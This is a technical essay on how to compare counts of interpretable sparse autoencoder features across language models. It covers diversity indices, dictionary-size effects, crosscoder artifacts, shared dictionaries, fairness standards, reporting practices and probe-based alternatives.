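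Measuring similarity by direction causes a different problem for the Leinster–Cobbold formula. Random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space have small cosine similarities, about half of them positive. If a researcher set the negative ones to zero, as the formula requires, 16,384 unrelated and equally active latents would have an average similarity of about 0.008. With so many latents, that would reduce the diversity from 16,384 to about 119. To prevent this, the researcher would have to treat low similarities as zero, which again requires choosing a cutoff. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) warns that the number of duplicate latents is sensitive to this choice, and groups latents at four cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9. Researchers could also report similarity-sensitive diversity at several cutoffs.

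### Rare features may be the point

A low weight on rare latents makes *F* steadier, but it can hide the difference a researcher is looking for. Suppose models A and B share 1,000 common features, and B also has 10,000 rare ones for obscure chemicals, small towns and minor languages. If the SAEs find all of these features and the rare ones share 1% of B's activation equally, the comparison depends on the order of the Hill number:

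| Order *q* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw count) | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,719 |
| 1 (*F*) | 1,000 | 1,082 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

*F* would be a reasonable measure of how evenly the models spread their activation over features, but it would be misleading as a measure of which model represents more obscure subjects.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, found the same weakness in the original Vendi score, which has order 1. In a collection with four kinds of item, one of them very rare, the score was about 3. Versions with an order below 1 came closer to 4, and Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images. For latents, however, a lower order also makes the result more sensitive to the amount of text and the activation threshold, and weighting was meant to reduce that sensitivity.

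As with species, researchers can report the effective number at several orders to see whether a ranking holds. Rankings in ecology often change with the order. Leinster and Cobbold cite a survey of seabed animals at 16 sites off Norway, where which of two sites was more diverse depended on the order in at least 53 of the 120 possible pairs.

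## When does a comparison between models mean anything?

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, counted 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model has 16 times as many parameters and 32 times as many counted features. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the count "scales meaningfully with model size". Larger models may represent more, but the method could have produced much of the difference in counts by itself.

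### From 433 features to 14,022

ScopeSAE is a TopK SAE that draws on several layers. For each token, it finds the layer whose activation most affects the model's prediction of the next token, and it learns from that activation alone. Zeng and colleagues gave every SAE about 100 million training tokens and eight latents per dimension of the model. They also allowed more latents to fire at once (*K*) in the wider models:

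| Model | Dimension | Dictionary size | *K* | Layers | Features counted | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 5–17 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 3–11 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 6–20 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 7–23 | 14,022 | 43% |

Llama-3.1-8B's dictionary is 4.6 times as large as Qwen2.5-0.5B's, and the share of its features that count as interpretable is 7.1 times as high. Multiplied together, these differences give the 32-fold gap in the counts. Between the two Llama models, the count rises only 2.6-fold, and the doubling of the dictionary accounts for most of that rise. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest share of interpretable features, although Llama-3.1-8B has the highest count.

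The very low share for Qwen2.5-0.5B may come from the definition of "interpretable". A latent counts if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts in ten million tokens. This rule doesn't test whether the latent has a describable meaning, which GPT-4o scored separately for 100 latents per method. Nearly every latent in the Qwen2.5-0.5B dictionary fired at least once, but the rule excluded about 94% of those.

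A fixed cut-off of 15 is probably stricter for small models. Before training, Zeng and colleagues rescale each activation vector so that its coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, which makes its length the square root of its dimension, or about 30 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each latent's direction has a length of about 1, so a latent at the cut-off adds a vector about half as long as the activation in the small model and less than a quarter as long in the large one. If the active latents' directions are at right angles to each other, at most three latents can exceed 15 on the same token in the small model, compared with 18 in the large one.

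One latent in Llama-3.2-1B, for imposing rules or penalties, peaks at about 22. If peaks shrank in proportion to the length of the activation vectors, a similar latent in Qwen2.5-0.5B would peak at 14.6 and wouldn't be counted. Peaks may shrink less, because fewer latents share each vector in the smaller model. Repeating the count with a cut-off proportional to vector length would show how much of the gap remains.

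The number of layers could also matter. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B can take activations from 17 layers, and the one for Qwen2.5-0.5B from 13. Zeng and colleagues checked 100 latents for Llama-3.2-1B and found that 87 each took all their strongest activations from a single layer. The same property could therefore have separate latents at different layers and be counted more than once, which is more likely when the SAE has more layers to draw from. The two models also come from different families, with different tokenizers and training text.

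Some other explanations for the gap look weaker. Tripling the training tokens and switching to a different text dataset raised the count for Llama-3.2-1B by only 6%, and the count varied by about 1% between training runs. The smaller model's SAE also reconstructed its activations better, leaving 17% of their squared length unexplained, compared with 30% for the Llama-3.1-8B SAE, so matching the SAEs on reconstruction might widen the gap.

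The count depended heavily on the method, even with the model fixed. On one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary TopK SAE gave 2,916 features and ScopeSAE gave 5,319, counted by the same rule. A 1.8-fold difference between two models would therefore mean little if their SAEs had different designs.

### Counts for a single task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, interpret their own counts more cautiously. They studied how models choose which of 15 software tools to call, such as one for weather or one for news. As a side analysis, they counted latents that were active for exactly one tool in Gemma 3 models of five sizes, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. For the instruction-tuned models, at two relative depths, the counts were:

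| Model | About 65% of the way through | About 85% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 9 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 125 | 81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 36 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 | 75 |

The 1B model has the highest count of interpretable features at both depths. At the greater depth, all the other models except the smallest have nearly the same count as the 1B model. A researcher who looked only at the smallest and largest models would conclude that the count grows with size.

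Wu and colleagues state that counts from different SAEs "are not directly comparable", and they flag their one Llama result because its SAE is four times as large. The counts were also poor predictors of whether altering a model's activations could change its choice of tool. The 270M model had more tool-specific latents before instruction tuning than after, but this intervention didn't work on the untuned version.

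### A power law from three models

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted only latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular". These are easier to verify than most latents because a researcher can check the word itself. Such latents made up 1.48% of the dictionary for GPT-2 small, 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B. A power law fitted to these three shares has an exponent of −0.51, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have about a third of the share.

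Cho and colleagues call the fit descriptive and say that three points are too few to distinguish a power law from other curves. The points may also not measure the same thing. The GPT-2 figure is the 364 latents found across all twelve layers divided by the 24,576 latents of a single layer. Dividing by the latents of all twelve layers gives 0.12%, which is lower than either Gemma figure. The 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B looks more like an average over layers, because it is below the 0.50% reported for that model's first layer. If both Gemma figures are averages, the three figures no longer decline steadily once GPT-2's is calculated the same way.

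The share of single-word latents also depends on the SAE. In GPT-2 small, it rose from 0.8% with four latents per dimension to 1.48% with 32, so a dictionary eight times as large had about fifteen times as many single-word latents. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ten SAEs of different designs and sizes gave shares from 0.38% to 1.00%, a 2.6-fold range that isn't much smaller than the 3.4-fold gap between the two Gemma models.

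The largest gap in the study was between SAE families. Single-word latents were 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. This comparison detected the latents from their activations, and Cho and colleagues explain that a conversion step in Llama Scope had changed how activations were distributed. A second method, which compares latents' directions with the model's input token vectors, classified 0.27% of latents across the Llama dictionaries as single-word, and between 0.26% and 0.96% of those in each Gemma dictionary. Most of the 46-fold gap therefore came from the detection method.

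### Crosscoders

Separate SAEs give each model its own list of latents. A crosscoder avoids the need to match these lists by training one dictionary on two models at once. It reads both models' activations for the same text and calculates one activation *f<sub>j</sub>* for each latent. Each latent then has two directions, which rebuild the activations of the two models separately:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{A}=\mathbf{b}^{A}+\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{A},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{B}=\mathbf{b}^{B}+\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{B}$$

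If a latent matters only to model B, its direction for model A should shrink to zero length. Researchers have used this to count what fine-tuning adds to a model, comparing the lengths of each latent's two directions and classing the latent as shared, exclusive to A or exclusive to B.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that such counts can be badly wrong. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using a crosscoder with the older penalty on the sum of activations. The crosscoder appeared to find 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model, but most represented something also present in the base model.

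The penalty can cause this error in two ways. First, it is proportional to the lengths of both directions, so it can shrink a weak but real direction to zero. Suppose a latent always has an activation of 1 and its true contribution to the base model has length *s*. With a direction of length *d*, the squared error is (*s* − *d*)² and the penalty is λ*d*. Their sum is smallest when *d* is *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is smaller than λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a latent that contributes 1.0 to the chat model and 0.15 to the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. It looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of the same feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

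The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents, one for each model. The penalty is 2*f* for a single latent with two directions of length 1, and also for two latents with one such direction each, so training doesn't favor the correct description. A researcher would then count the shared feature as two features, one exclusive to each model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents whose directions matched exactly.

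To detect both problems, they calculated how much of each supposedly exclusive latent would best fit the base model's activations, then divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Calculating the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for the leftover error shows which problem occurred, because a feature lost to shrinkage remains in the error, while a decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction because other latents reconstruct it.

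A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both errors. It has no penalty that shrinks directions, and representing one feature with two latents would use two of the limited number that can be active. It appeared to find fewer chat-only latents than the older design, but a larger number of them were genuine, so ranking the two designs by raw count reversed their order by correct count.

With a good crosscoder, researchers can count differences between two models within one dictionary, but not everything either model represents. A shared latent reduces the error for both models, whereas an exclusive one helps only one of them, so training tends to favour shared latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) deals with this by reserving some latents for each model in advance, which helps researchers find differences between models with different architectures. But the number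 reserved for each model is a design choice, so it isn't evidence of how many features only that model has.

### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is meant to represent the same thing in all four models. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut the text into short stretches that end at the same place for every tokenizer. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

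To see how widely the models share each latent, Ognev and colleagues let each model choose its own active latents and calculated

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

where *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of tokens on which model *m* selects the latent. This is a Hill number of order 2, with models in place of species. It is 4 if all the models select the latent equally often, and 1.4 if one selects it 3,000 times and the others 200 times each. Most latents were close to 4.

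With such a dictionary, a researcher could run two models on the same documents, count the latents selected for each, and correct for sampling effort as if counting species, without having to match latents between models. But this would compare how much of a shared list each model uses, and the training method helps determine what is on that list. During training, Ognev and colleagues make all four models use the same latents for a given stretch of text, and they reward latents that are selected for one model and also help rebuild the others. A feature that only one model has would therefore be of little use, and training could easily leave it out. They can also attach a new model later without changing the dictionary, but the dictionary would have no latents for any of its features that the original four models lacked.

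Another shared design, SPARC, shows how much the training method can affect usage. When latents were selected separately for each model, Gemma used only about a quarter of the SPARC dictionary, while the other models used most of it. A simple count would make Gemma look far poorer than the rest, probably because SPARC fit Gemma poorly rather than because Gemma lacks features. SPARC explained only 25% of the variance in Gemma's activations under these conditions, while SharedSAE explained 82%.

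### Three standards of fairness

Researchers who train a separate SAE for each model have to decide what would make the comparison fair. They could use the same settings for every model, the same number of latents per dimension, or dictionaries that are equally complete.

**Equal settings.** Even if two models' SAEs have the same dictionary size, L0 and training text, these settings may suit one model better than the other. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 18 per dimension in Qwen2.5-0.5B but four in Llama-3.1-8B. The same settings can also leave different numbers of latents alive. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares SAE designs and finds nearly equal shares of interpretable latents when the numbers of live latents are matched. Without the training step that keeps latents alive, one design has more interpretable latents in total only because fewer of its latents die. The same could happen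 when one SAE design is used on two models.

Fixed thresholds cause a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looks for latents that fire on at least 90% of a task's examples and finds between 4 and 78, depending on the task and the SAE design. The paper warns that the raw counts are hard to compare because designs differ in how often their latents fire. It relies instead on which latents the tasks share and on the effect of removing latents.

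Zeng and colleagues gave each model the same number of latents per dimension. Wider models therefore get larger dictionaries, which builds part of the expected result into the comparison. If 40% of latents counted as features in every model, Llama-3.1-8B would have 4.6 times as many as Qwen2.5-0.5B merely because it has 4.6 times as many dimensions. This standard would be fair if the number of features grew in proportion to the dimension, but the superposition hypothesis gives no reason to expect that.

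**Equal completeness.** The closest match to comparing species at equal coverage is to enlarge each dictionary until both SAEs capture the same share of what their models represent. Researchers usually measure this by explained variance or by recovered loss. For recovered loss, they replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts the next token:

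$$\text{recovered loss}=1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

*L*<sub>removed</sub> is the model's loss when the activations carry no information. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.1 and *L*<sub>removed</sub> is 8.0, the SAE recovers 98%. Zeng and colleagues calculate *L*<sub>removed</sub> by setting activations to zero, and Ognev and colleagues by setting them to their average. If setting them to zero gave a loss of 13.0 instead of 8.0, the same SAE would score 99%, so papers that use different methods may report different scores for the same SAE.

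The two measures can also disagree, so SAEs matched on one can differ widely on the other. The separate SAEs that Ognev and colleagues trained for comparison explain almost the same variance in Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2, 80.7% and 81.2%. But they recover 93.7% of the loss for Llama and 97.1% for OLMo, so the Llama SAE leaves more than twice as much unrecovered. In a more extreme case, ScopeSAE reconstructs Llama-3.2-1B's activations less accurately than an ordinary TopK SAE but recovers 103% of the loss, because the model predicts text slightly better with the reconstruction than with its own activations.

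Researchers would learn little about rare features even from a match on both measures. Equal completeness is still the most defensible of the three standards because it at least adapts the dictionary to the model. It works best as a check on a ranking that researchers have also tested at several dictionary sizes.

### How the standard can decide the winner

Suppose a researcher finds 12,000 interpretable features in model A with a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 30,000 with one of 131,072. Model B yields 14,000 and 24,000. If each count follows a power law between the two sizes, they grow as

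$$A(N)=12{,}000\left(\frac{N}{16{,}384}\right)^{0.44},\qquad B(N)=14{,}000\left(\frac{N}{16{,}384}\right)^{0.26}$$

The curves cross at about 38,000 latents, where both models have about 17,400 features. Suppose also that A has 4,096 dimensions and B has 2,048, and that an SAE needs 131,072 latents to explain 80% of the variance in A but only 16,384 in B. The result then depends on the standard:

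| Standard | Model A | Model B | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents each | 12,000 | 14,000 | B |
| 131,072 latents each | 30,000 | 24,000 | A |
| Eight latents per dimension | 16,300 | 14,000 | A |
| 80% of variance explained | 30,000 | 14,000 | A |

All four rows describe the same two models. Even the results from the larger dictionaries are inconclusive, because the curves could cross again beyond 131,072 latents.

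A ranking is reasonable only if one model's curve stays above the other's at every size tested, and it applies only to that range. Two sizes are too few to show this, since the curves can cross twice between those sizes. Testing four or five sizes, with L0 tuned at each, would be much more convincing.

The curves also have margins of error. If the researcher estimated each count by scoring 200 latents, B's lead at the smaller size would be 2,000, give or take about 1,300. A's lead at the larger size would be 6,000, give or take about 10,400, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the order had changed. The researcher would need to score about 600 latents from each of the larger dictionaries for a lead of that size to exceed its margin of error.

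### Which comparisons are easiest?

The simplest comparison uses one model and one dictionary on two collections of text, such as medical articles and novels. Every latent means the same thing in both, and the only difference in sampling effort is the amount of text, which rarefaction can correct for. The result shows which collection activates more of the dictionary. It could still mislead if the SAE was trained on little medical text and therefore lacked medical latents.

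Comparing two checkpoints of one model, such as those before and after fine-tuning, is harder. The dimension and usually the tokenizer stay the same, so both checkpoints can process identical tokens, and a crosscoder can give them a common dictionary. But fine-tuning can change the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model, which made even shared latents look slightly more chat-specific. With separate SAEs, the result can depend on the layer. Wu and colleagues counted tool-specific latents in Gemma 3 4B before and after instruction tuning. The count barely changed at layer 17 (49 to 50) but fell from 73 to 36 at layer 22. In the 1B model, it rose from 19 to 125 at layer 17.

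Layers of one model also share a dimension and a tokenizer, but they perform different computations, and a larger dictionary helps some more than others. Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE on each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B and counted between 2,675 and 3,135 features in each. The two highest counts differ by only 27, less than the typical variation of 46 between ScopeSAE training runs on the same model. Adding the layers' counts together would include many features more than once, because each layer passes most of its information to the next.

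Comparisons between models are the hardest because the models can differ in dimension, depth, tokenizer, training text and activation scale all at once. Even "ten million tokens" may refer to different amounts of text, because one tokenizer may split a passage into more pieces than another. It is safer to measure the text in documents or characters and give both models the same passages.

### What a comparison should report

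Readers can't judge a difference between two counts without knowing how the researchers obtained them. At a minimum, they need:

- the models, the layers and the text, with the number of documents and their length
- the SAE design, dictionary size, L0, number of training tokens and share of dead latents for each model
- the activation threshold, in absolute terms and relative to the size of each model's activations
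- the minimum firing rate, the interpretability test and its pass mark, the judge, and the number of latents scored
- the rule for merging similar latents, and the count before and after merging
- explained variance and recovered loss, including how the researchers removed the activations
- counts at several dictionary sizes, with margins of error, and from several random seeds
- the count from a randomised copy of each model, and an effective number alongside the raw count.

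Training SAEs with several random seeds matters most for the larger model. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on larger models tend to share fewer latents between runs, so a single run is a less reliable guide to a large model than to a small one.

Few researchers have the resources to do all of this for every model. If they have to choose, counts at several dictionary sizes are probably more useful than a single count with a very precise interpretability test, because changing the dictionary size can reverse the models' ranking.

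### Testing a fixed list of concepts

A researcher may be able to test whether one model represents more subjects than another without counting latents. They could draw up a list of concepts in advance, such as 1,000 chemicals, towns, legal terms and grammatical forms. For each concept, they would train a linear probe on each model's activations and record whether it could recognise the concept in new text. The result wouldn't depend on the dictionary size, feature splitting or random seed of an SAE.

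Testing the same concepts in both models also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 820 of the 1,000 concepts pass in model A and 790 in model B, with 60 passing only in A and 30 only in B. The difference is 30 concepts, give or take about 19, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the researcher had tested each model on a separate random list, the margin of error would be about 35, and a lead of 30 could plausibly be due to chance.

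A probe can succeed because the answer is obvious from the text. Wu and colleagues tried to read from a model's activations which tool a request called for. On one benchmark, a separate program that saw only the request's wording did about as well. A fair test therefore needs to compare each model's probe results with results from the text alone and from an untrained copy of the model. It should also include cases where the wording doesn't give the answer away.

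The list also limits what the test can find. If it contains mostly common concepts, both models may pass on nearly all of them, and the test will miss differences in their knowledge of rare ones. Grouping the concepts by how often they appear in ordinary text and reporting results for each group would show where one model falls behind. No list written by people can include properties that a model represents but nobody has thought to name, so finding those is still a good reason to train an SAE.
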